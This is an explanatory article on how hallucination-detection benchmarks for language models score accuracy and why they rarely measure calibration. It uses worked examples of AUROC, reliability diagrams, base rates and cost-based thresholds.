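# Evaluating calibration alongside accuracy in hallucination detection benchmarks

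## What does a hallucination detector output, and what is calibration?

A hallucination is content in a large language model's output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. It usually reads as fluently as the rest of the output, so it is hard to spot from the wording. A hallucination detector is any system that judges whether an output contains a hallucination. It may be a second language model prompted to check the text, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a formula applied to the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of outputs already labelled, mostly by human annotators.

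Many detectors attach a number between 0 and 1 to each verdict, and most users will read that number as the probability of a hallucination. A detector is calibrated if this reading is correct. For example, about 80% of the outputs that a calibrated detector scores at 0.8 contain a hallucination.

### False, or merely unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. A model that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town contradicts world knowledge, since Cape Town has never hosted them. A model can also contradict a text it was given. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. Both examples come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that separates hallucinations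 by the source they depart from. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detection benchmarks, draws a similar distinction between factuality (agreement with world knowledge) and source faithfulness (support from the supplied text).

Benchmarks define hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues count output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, so a model whose training data stops in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, although the answer is out of date. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) counts any nonfactual content. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses five types, including contradictions within a response and violations of the user's instructions. These differences affect how a detector's probabilities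 should be evaluated, as well as its verdicts. If a detector gives a 0.8 probability that a response contradicts known facts, but the benchmark labels record whether the response is unsupported by the document, the probability can look badly wrong even if it is accurate for the event the detector is predicting.

### Verdicts, probabilities and raw scores

The simplest detector returns only yes or no. Others return a number in the form of a probability, but they produce it in quite different ways. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024), the report on a detection contest known as SHROOM, describes a baseline that returns both. A language model is given a context and a sentence, and answers whether the context supports the sentence. The hallucination probability comes from the probability the model gives to the first word of its answer. Liu and colleagues tested "decision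 models", which choose among fixed labels and return a probability for each instead of writing text. For comparison, they also asked gpt-6-sol, an ordinary generative model, to write down its own estimate.

Many detectors start from a raw score. A common way to produce one is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generates 20 further responses to the same prompt and uses a language model to check each sentence of the original response against each of them. A response counts as 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the case is unclear, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of the 20 responses fail to support a sentence and the other 6 support it, the sentence scores 0.7, but the procedure does not guarantee that 70% of sentences with that score are false.

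Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, works on meanings instead of wordings. The method groups the sampled answers into clusters, putting two answers together when each implies the other, and then computes

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where, in the simplest version, P(C) is the share of answers that fall in cluster C. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues aim the method at arbitrary errors, such as a model that gives the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly and sometimes not. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time also scores 0, so zero entropy does not mean zero probability of error.

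Rescaling a raw score to run from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. Bouchard and Chauhan convert semantic entropy to a confidence by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. They also use a simpler score, the share of the other samples that exactly match the original answer. If ten answers, including the original, split evenly between "1997" and "1998", the rescaled entropy gives a confidence of 0.70, while the match rate is 4/9, or 0.44. Both are legitimate measures of agreement, but because they differ, they cannot both be the probability that the original answer is right.

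### Whose confidence?

"Confidence" in this literature can refer to the model that answers a question or to the separate detector that checks the answer. Answer confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, as when it states that it is 90% sure. The detector reads the answer and returns a hallucination probability p, and verdict confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose. If p is 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.5, the detector labels the answer "sound" with a verdict confidence of 0.7. With this cut-off, verdict confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5. A p of 0.05 and a p of 0.95 both give a verdict confidence of 0.95, but the verdicts are opposite.

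Benchmarks differ in whether they record a detector's probability of hallucination or the answering model's confidence. SHROOM collected a label and a hallucination probability for each output, and Liu and colleagues also analyse the judging system's probabilities. Question-answering benchmarks mostly record answer confidence. SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), obtains it in two ways: the model states a percentage, or the researchers count how often it repeats the same answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions, models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, does the same. Semantic entropy doesn't fit neatly into either group, since people use it as a detector but it measures the answering model's own uncertainty. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently.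 Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that some researchers treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as interchangeable, while others keep "confidence" for a single response.

If a hallucination means a wrong answer, then one minus the model's confidence in its answer is a hallucination probability, and the model can act as its own detector. This doesn't work under a source-based definition. The model that answered "Paris" may be entirely confident and factually correct, while its answer is still a hallucination relative to the document.

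This confusion affects how people read calibration results. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the high calibration error of the tested models as "indicative of hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects with two extreme cases. If a model always states 0% confidence, it has no calibration error when every answer is a hallucination, and the worst possible calibration error when every answer is right. The second case seems decisive. The first depends on the definition of hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes counting only confident errors, which would exclude errors stated with 0% confidence. Under either definition, calibration of answer confidence describes the model that answers and does not show whether a separate detector's probabilities can be trusted.

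### Threshold and base rate

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the value beyond which the detector flags an output. Liu and colleagues flag an output when p exceeds 0.5. When the score expresses confidence in the output, as with Bouchard and Chauhan, the detector instead flags anything below the threshold. For a hallucination probability, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed hallucinations. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat thresholding as part of the measurement, so a published score describes a detector with a particular threshold on a particular benchmark.

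The base rate is the share of outputs in a collection that contain a hallucination, and it varies widely between benchmarks. In Manakul and colleagues' collection, 73% of the 1,908 sentences are at least partly false. In SHROOM, the base rate is about 41% on one track and 37% on the other, so a detector that labels every output hallucination-free is right about 59% of the time on the first track and 63% on the second. Across Liu and colleagues' five types of hallucination, the base rate ranges from 21% for factual contradictions and fabrications to 70% for violated instructions.

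Whether a detector is calibrated also depends on the base rate. If a detector is calibrated on a collection with a base rate of 21%, half of the outputs it scores at 0.5 contain hallucinations. For this to hold, a score of 0.5 must be about 3.8 times as common among hallucinated outputs as among sound ones. If that ratio stays the same in a collection with a base rate of 70%, about 90% of the outputs scored at 0.5 contain a hallucination. The detector still ranks outputs as well as before, but its probabilities are now far too low.

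### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates hallucinated outputs from sound ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't have to be probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, but this result does not apply to every kind of hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older open models and found useful separation for short factual answers, but often little for answers that should be based on a supplied document. For one model, Llama-2-13B, answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the document task, higher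 than any of the 46 scores.

Calibration concerns the values themselves. For a hallucination probability the condition is

P(hallucination | stated probability = p) = p, for every p that the detector uses.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration in terms of verdict confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A system is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Calibration is always measured against labels, so faulty labels distort the measurement. On the questions that *HLE-Verified* revised, the calibration error of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74% to 45% after the revision.

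### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram for verdict confidence shows calibration by grouping predictions into bins of similar confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and plotting the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the diagrams Liu and colleagues drew, gpt-6-luna's verdicts on whether responses fit a supplied context were correct less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

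There is a second version, which plots the share of outputs that contain a hallucination against p. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends checking the axis labels for this reason, and a small invented case shows why it matters:

| Stated p | Outputs | With a hallucination | Verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | hallucinated | 70 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | sound | 90 |

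Verdict confidence is 0.8 in both rows, and 160 of the 200 verdicts are correct. The confidence diagram therefore has one point, exactly on the diagonal. The diagram for p has two points, at heights 0.7 and 0.1, and both are below the diagonal because the detector overstates the risk of hallucination in both rows. These errors cancel in the confidence diagram because both kinds of verdict fall in the same bin.

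Guo and colleagues warn that the points don't show how many predictions each one represents, so a histogram often accompanies the plot. With little data, the plot can also depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

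### One without the other

A detector's scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish hallucinated outputs from correct ones. If a detector assigned 0.37 to every output on the SHROOM track where 37% of outputs contain a hallucination, its calibration would be perfect, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Real systems can also separate the two less well than their reliability diagrams suggest. Yona and colleagues simulated answer confidences for a model that is wrong 25% of the time, matching a published reliability diagram that runs close to the diagonal. The AUROC was only 0.71, and withholding the least confident answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones.

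A detector can also separate hallucinated outputs from sound ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a detector assigns 0.9 to every hallucinated output and 0.7 to every sound one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.8 classifies every output correctly. But none of the outputs scored 0.7 contain a hallucination, and a user who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 will see every output flagged.

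This kind of fault is easier to repair. Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled data kept separate from the test set. Temperature scaling, a common form, divides the log-odds of every probability by one constant. With a constant of 2, for instance, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out. Recalibration can't help the detector that assigns 0.37 to everything, because any function of the score gives identical scores the same output.

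## How do hallucination detection benchmarks score accuracy?

A benchmark ranks detectors on a leaderboard by a single number, calculated by comparing each detector's verdicts or scores with the benchmark's labels. The choice of formula matters most when hallucinations are rare, because a detector that never finds any can then do well under some formulas.

### From verdicts to a number

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain a hallucination. A detector flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

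| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| Sound | 95 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) |

The common metrics all come from these four counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of verdicts that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged outputs that really contain a hallucination.
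- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], the mean of the shares of hallucinated and of sound outputs labelled correctly.

The next table compares this detector with one that flags nothing. It also shows how the same detector would score on a benchmark where half the outputs contain a hallucination, assuming it still catches 80% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

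| | Detector, 5% hallucinated | Detector, 50% hallucinated | Flags nothing, 5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 29.6% | 88.9% | undefined |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| F1 | 43.2% | 84.2% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 85.0% | 50.0% |

When hallucinations are rare, a detector that flags nothing still scores high accuracy. In a set of 1,000 outputs with 50 hallucinations, it would be 95% accurate. Rarity also lowers precision, and F1 with it, because even a low false-alarm rate among the 950 sound outputs can produce more flags than the 50 hallucinated ones. Recall and balanced accuracy stay the same but become noisier, since one extra miss among 50 hallucinated outputs lowers recall by two percentage points.

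When hallucinations are common, a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging everything, because F1 ignores true negatives. In the SelfCheckGPT collection, where 73% of sentences are at least partly false, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 84%.

### From scores to AUROC

A benchmark that uses AUROC can avoid choosing a threshold. With ties included, the formula is

AUROC = P(hallucinated output scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

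For example, suppose a detector gives three hallucinated outputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-hallucinated outputs scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated output has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs that contain one of each, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. For a detector that returns only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

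AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. This makes it useful for comparing collections, but it hides the problem in the table above, since flags can be right 30% of the time for one user and 89% for another at the same AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on the base rate. A random score gets about 0.05 if 5% of outputs contain a hallucination, and about 0.5 if half do. Another option is FPR@95TPR, the share of sound outputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the hallucinated ones.

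### Benchmarks that ask for yes or no

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is an early large benchmark. It includes 30,000 hallucinated outputs written by ChatGPT, divided equally between answers to questions, dialogue replies and news summaries. For each one, ChatGPT wrote two false versions and was then prompted to pick the more plausible. Another 5,000 items are ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests, chosen because repeated responses to the same request disagreed most. Three people judged each of these, and the majority decided the label.

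On the three generated sets, a model receives either the hallucinated version or the correct one, chosen at random, and labels it as hallucinated or not. The score is accuracy, so random guessing gets about 50%. ChatGPT got 62.59% on question answering and 58.53% on summaries. Supplying facts from Wikipedia raised its question-answering score to 76.83%, so the score depends on both the model and the evidence it receives.

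Only 977 of the 5,000 ordinary responses, or 19.5%, contain a hallucination, so a model that always answered "no" would score 80.5%. None of the 11 models in the main results table scores higher. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored 80.42%, although a later table in the same paper gives ChatGPT 86.22%. Vicuna scored 19.48%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "yes". Because the classes are so uneven, accuracy on this set may reflect a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" more than its ability to recognise a hallucination.

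BenHalluEval, a Bengali benchmark from May 2026, deals with this directly. Adib, Sani and colleagues (2026), in *BenHalluEval*, had GPT-5.4 write 12,000 hallucinated outputs, using a prompt for question answering that closely follows HaluEval's. The tasks are question answering in Bengali, the same questions in a mixture of Bengali and English, summaries of health queries, and mathematical reasoning. Seven models give yes/no verdicts on two separate tracks, one with correct outputs and one with hallucinated outputs. The headline score averages the two error rates:

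BenHalluScore = ½ (share of correct outputs flagged + share of hallucinated outputs missed) × 100%.

BenHalluScore is 100% minus balanced accuracy, so lower is better, and always giving the same answer scores 50%. On Bengali question answering, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 13.90% of correct answers and missed 17.23% of hallucinated ones, for a score of 15.56%. The choice of metric makes a large difference here because the task has 4,000 hallucinated answers and only 1,000 correct ones. Mistral-nemo-12B flagged 87.70% of correct answers and missed 19.98% of hallucinated ones, while LLaMA-3.1-8B flagged 13.80% and missed 81.63%. Accuracy over all 5,000 answers would be about 66% for Mistral and 32% for LLaMA, but their BenHalluScores are 53.84% and 47.71%, which puts both near chance and LLaMA slightly ahead.

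A BenHalluScore of 0% means only that every verdict was right. Adib and colleagues call the score a calibration metric and describe 0% as perfect calibration, but the models give no probabilities that could be calibrated.

### Benchmarks that rank outputs by score

In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) later criticised HaluEval's artificial hallucinations. In the question-answering set, the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more, without checking any facts, would therefore be right about 92% of the time, compared with 62.59% for ChatGPT.

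RealHall uses errors that arose naturally in models' answers. Two of its four datasets test whether an answer follows from a supplied text, one with questions about Covid-19 research and the other with questions that need arithmetic or counting. The other two test world knowledge, using trivia and general requests to an assistant. Most of the responses came from GPT-3.5. Human annotators labelled some of them, but GPT-4 labelled the trivia and Covid-19 answers, and automatic labelling introduces errors.

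The paper that introduces RealHall also introduces a detector, ChainPoll. It asks GPT-3.5 whether a response contains a hallucination, usually five times, with step-by-step reasoning each time, and returns the share of "yes" answers. With five runs, the possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The researchers say in a footnote that they assume only that higher scores mean a hallucination is more likely, so they use AUROC rather than treating the scores as probabilities. ChainPoll averaged 0.781 over the four datasets, ranging from 0.697 on the assistant requests to 0.847 on trivia, and the best competing method averaged 0.673. Both researchers worked for Galileo, which sells ChainPoll as part of its platform, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

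The most systematic of these benchmarks is from June 2026. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, argue that published detector scores are hard to compare because researchers use different models, prompts and datasets. They put 16 detectors through one pipeline covering 17 datasets, from trivia and summarisation to code and tool use:

1. A language model answers each prompt. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters go through the full benchmark.
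2. The pipeline stores the answer, five further sampled answers, word probabilities and internal activations, so that all detectors work from the same material.
3. GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with reference answers and labels it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark drops abstentions.
4. Each detector gives the remaining answers a score, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Detectors that need training use 60% of the data, and 20% serves as the test set.
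5. AUROC is the primary metric. The protocol also provides for AUPR and FPR@95TPR, and a separate analysis records running time.

No detector performs best in every setting. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, has the highest average for Llama-3.1-8B at 78.4%, but its score varies by task, with 93.2% on tool calls and 66.6% on news summaries. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND ranks first. Semantic entropy averages between 58% and 62% across the four models, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found in their experiments. The models, tasks and labelling procedure all differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause, but it supports the argument for a shared pipeline.

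Some test sets are tiny. On HumanEval, a coding dataset with 33 test examples, MIND's AUROC is 67.8%, with a 95% interval from 44.8% to 86.5%. The benchmark also uses the test set to decide whether high or low values of each score indicate hallucination, and none of the AUROCs it reports is below 50%. If it chooses whichever direction separates the outputs better, as this pattern suggests, a useless detector would tend to score slightly above chance. A user without labels could not choose the direction this way.

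### How much depends on the benchmark

Belikova and Rykov make a more general argument about comparisons of this kind in their October 2026 meta-study. They write a detector's score as

S(d; B) = E[μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)].

The detector d receives an input x, an output y and some evidence E. The function Π converts the detector's result into the form the benchmark needs, for instance by applying a threshold. The metric μ compares the converted result with the label ℓ, and E[ ] averages over the benchmark's examples. Only d is a property of the detector alone, so two published scores are directly comparable only if the other parts are similar enough.

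**Data construction.** The meta-study separates hallucinations that arise naturally, those that researchers provoke (for example, by withholding a document the model needs), and those that researchers write or insert. Natural errors are closer to those in real use but hard to control, while artificial ones can contain giveaways, such as the length difference in HaluEval.

Friel and Sanyal give an example of how the capability of the model that wrote the responses can change a comparison between detectors. SummEval is an older collection of summaries from 24 models, some of which wrote nearly incoherent text. GPTScore, a detector based on how probable a language model finds the text, does about as well there as ChainPoll, with a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.460 against 0.427. On RealHall, its AUROC is 0.524, barely above chance, against ChainPoll's 0.781. Friel and Sanyal attribute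 this to modern models assigning low probability to incoherent text, so GPTScore only has to recognise bad writing on SummEval, an advantage it loses when a capable model wrote the responses.

A benchmark can label whole responses, individual claims or the exact words that are wrong. If a response makes ten claims and one is false, a response-level benchmark counts the whole response as hallucinated, while a claim-level benchmark records nine supported claims out of ten. Claim-level scores also depend on how the text is split into claims, since splitting one claim into two changes the denominator.

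A detector's score depends on the metric. Suppose an annotator marks "in March 1840" as hallucinated and a detector marks only "1840". A metric that requires identical boundaries gives 0. Character-level F1 gives 0.47, because the detector marked 4 of the annotator's 13 characters and no others. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1, because the detector's span lies inside the annotator's. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on which unit is scored and the metric usually used for that unit.

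They also tested this on 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings separately. They treated one annotator's markings as the prediction and the others' as the reference. When the reference expanded from words marked by most of the other annotators to words marked by any of them, the exact-match score fell from 0.288 to 0.071, while Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750. But Span Coverage F1 is easy to exploit, because marking one character inside every reference span earns a perfect score while covering about 3% of the text that should be marked. Because they compared metrics on human annotations and ran no detectors, the experiment doesn't show how often changing the metric would reorder a real leaderboard.

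### Do these benchmarks measure calibration?

None of the four benchmarks reports a calibration measure.

| Benchmark | Where the hallucinations come from | Detector returns | Main score | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (2023) | Mostly written by ChatGPT on request | Yes or no | Accuracy | None |
| RealHall (2023) | Ordinary model responses | Score | AUROC | None |
| BenHalluEval (May 2026) | Written by GPT-5.4 on request | Yes or no | Average of two error rates | None |
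| OpenHalDet (June 2026) | Ordinary model responses | Score | AUROC | None |

HaluEval and BenHalluEval don't measure calibration because they collect only yes or no answers, which include no probability to check. Other researchers have since collected probabilities on HaluEval's data and measured their calibration. SHROOM partly addresses calibration by correlating the detector's probability with the share of annotators who saw a hallucination.

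RealHall and OpenHalDet collect scores, some of which are probabilities. One detector in OpenHalDet asks the model for its confidence between 0 and 1, and Li, Fang and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is "poorly aligned with factual truthfulness". Their evidence is a low AUROC, 58.0% on average for Llama-3.2-3B. AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates true answers from false ones, but not whether it is too high or too low. They list calibration among the further steps that a detector would need before high-stakes use.

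Friel and Sanyal describe how Galileo's product turns a measure of word-level uncertainty into a probability, using constants chosen so that its predictions are unbiased on one of the RealHall datasets. This is a form of recalibration, but the paper doesn't report how well the resulting probabilities match the frequency of hallucinations on other data.

### The case for accuracy and ranking

Verdict-based scores are easy to compute and explain, and they work for commercial detectors that return only yes or no. AUROC lets researchers compare detectors whose scores measure different things, as long as the scores point in the same direction. In OpenHalDet, some detectors return a probability, some an entropy, and others a measure of similarity between answers. Calibration error, by contrast, can't be computed from a raw entropy.

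Many users also need a detector only to rank outputs by risk. If a team produces 1,000 summaries a day and has time to check 100, it should check the 100 with the highest scores. It makes no difference whether the riskiest summary scores 0.9 or 0.3. Other users want to set their own threshold, because a missed error does more harm in a hospital than in a trivia app. A benchmark that fixed the threshold at 0.5 would penalise a detector for a setting that these users would change anyway. Since poor scaling is easier to repair than poor separation, it is reasonable to ask first how well a detector separates hallucinated outputs from the rest.

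This argument works best for users who have labelled examples from their own setting. To choose a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, or one at which most flags are right, users need to know how scores relate to errors in the outputs they handle. AUROC doesn't measure this, and a threshold taken from a benchmark where half the outputs contain a hallucination can give mostly false alarms in a setting where only 5% do.

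## What is lost when a benchmark ignores confidence?

Two detectors can have the same accuracy and AUROC even though relying on one does far more harm than relying on the other. A small invented example shows how.

### Three detectors and ten outputs

Suppose a benchmark has ten outputs, five of which contain a hallucination. Detectors A and B both flag the same five outputs, four of them correctly, and both clear the other five, missing one hallucination. They differ only in the hallucination probabilities they assign. A third detector, C, assigns every output a probability of 0.5.

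| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p for the five outputs that A and B flag (four hallucinated) | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| p for the five outputs that A and B clear (one hallucinated) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A and B each classify eight of the ten outputs correctly. AUROC compares each hallucinated output with each sound one, which makes 25 pairs. For both detectors, the hallucinated output scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8, and scores lower in 1. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.8. C gives every output a score of 0.5, so every pair ties, and it flags nothing because 0.5 doesn't exceed the usual threshold.

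AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy also stay the same as long as no score crosses the threshold. Dividing B's log-odds by 3.3 turns its probabilities into A's without changing any of these metrics. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling with a constant of 1.69 left a trained classifier's accuracy and F1 on HaluEval unchanged.

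But only A's probabilities are calibrated on these ten outputs. Four of the five outputs that A scores at 0.8 contain a hallucination, as do four of the five that B scores at 0.99.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a human check costs $1 and always catches a hallucination, while releasing a hallucinated output costs $20. Releasing an output with hallucination probability p then costs 20p dollars on average, and checking it costs $1 whatever p is. The user should check when 20p > 1, that is, when p exceeds 0.05.

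In general, if a check costs C and a released hallucination costs L, the threshold is C/L. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) gives the equivalent formula a/(a + b), where a is the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a miss. Here a is 1 and b is 19, because missing a hallucination saves the 1 that checking it would have cost.

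All of A's probabilities are above 0.05, so A's user checks all ten outputs and pays 10. B's user checks the five outputs at 0.99 and releases the five at 0.01. One of the released outputs contains a hallucination, so B's user pays 5 + 20 = 25. Based on B's probabilities, this user expected to pay only 6, with 5 for the checks and 5 × 0.01 × 20 = 1 for the released outputs.

| Cost of a released hallucination | Threshold | A | B | C |
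|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

C does as well as A in the first row because the best policy there is to check everything, which a user can do without a detector. In the second row, checking only the flagged outputs is better, but C can't identify them. B's overconfidence does no harm in the second row because 0.2 and 0.01 are both below the threshold.

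Flores and colleagues show that ranking detectors by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost when C/L is 1/2, meaning that a released hallucination costs twice as much as a check. The usual threshold of 0.5 comes from the same assumption, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives it for the case where both kinds of error cost the same. These costs rarely apply in a hospital or a law firm. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was still the most common metric for yes/no classifiers at two of the conferences, while the Brier score and log loss, which assess probabilities, were rare at all three.

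Benchmark designers can't know how serious each kind of error is for every user, so some newer scores average over many possible weightings of errors. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) propose one such score in *ECUASn*. They consider it a major flaw that ranking metrics don't penalise overstated or understated uncertainty.

### How bad the errors are, and which cases need a person

A and B make the same two errors, one false alarm and one miss. A's verdict confidence is 0.8 in both cases, which implies that one verdict in five will be wrong, and this matches its actual error rate. B's confidence implies only one wrong verdict in a hundred. Liu and colleagues measure this problem by the share of a detector's errors made with a verdict confidence of 0.9 or more, which is 0% for A and 100% for B. Many real detectors are also overconfident, as a later section shows.

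This matters when a team uses confidence to decide which verdicts a person should review. If the team accepts every verdict with a confidence of 0.9 or above and sends the rest to a person, that person reviews all ten of A's verdicts but none of B's, so the team accepts both of B's errors.

When a judge's confidence is informative, sending only its low-confidence cases to a more expensive model can save a lot of money. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. On 3,000 question-answering items from HaluEval, they accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6. This sent 17% of the answers to GPT-6 and kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy for a fifth of its fee. But on HaluEval's ordinary responses, which come with no reference text, Jev's confidence was no better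 than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no threshold would have helped.

Some routing only requires confidence scores that rank decisions by how likely they are to be correct. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the same judge on 44 benchmarks of language-model failures, six of them about hallucination. Keeping only the most confident half of its decisions raised the median accuracy from 79% to 93%. A team needs calibrated scores only if it also wants to estimate how many errors remain in the half it accepts, or how many reviewers to hire.

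### Comparing and combining detectors

If two detectors are calibrated on the same kind of output, a score of 0.8 means the same thing from both. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists this as a basic benefit of calibration, because it lets people combine scores without converting them first.

Suppose another calibrated detector gives 0.9 to an output that A scores at 0.2 and B at 0.01. Averaging 0.9 with A's score gives 0.55, so the output is flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but averaging it with B's score gives 0.455, so the output passes. B has more influence on the result only because its scores are more extreme.

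Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, recalibrated up to ten scores and combined them with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the combination was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the best single score. The gain on HaluEval's summaries was smaller, from 69% to 71%. On BIG-bench, accuracy rose but F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.60. They used 80% of each dataset for calibration, so the results don't show how well the method works with few labels.

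### Can the user just tune the threshold?

However, a user with labelled outputs doesn't need to trust the detector's probabilities. B's user could try each policy on the ten outputs and find that checking everything costs 10, checking only the flagged outputs costs 25, and checking nothing costs 100. Any threshold below 0.01 gives the best result, and B is then as useful as A. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold in this way amounts to recalibrating the detector. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) adds that AUROC ignores calibration no more than accuracy does, and recommends reporting a calibration measure alongside whichever metric a benchmark uses.

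Tuning a threshold works well when the labelled outputs resemble the ones the detector will judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic scores with human labels. For outputs from a single model, thresholds chosen on part of the data did almost as well as the best thresholds in hindsight. But the best threshold differed between models. For ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, it was lower for a model that wrote longer answers.

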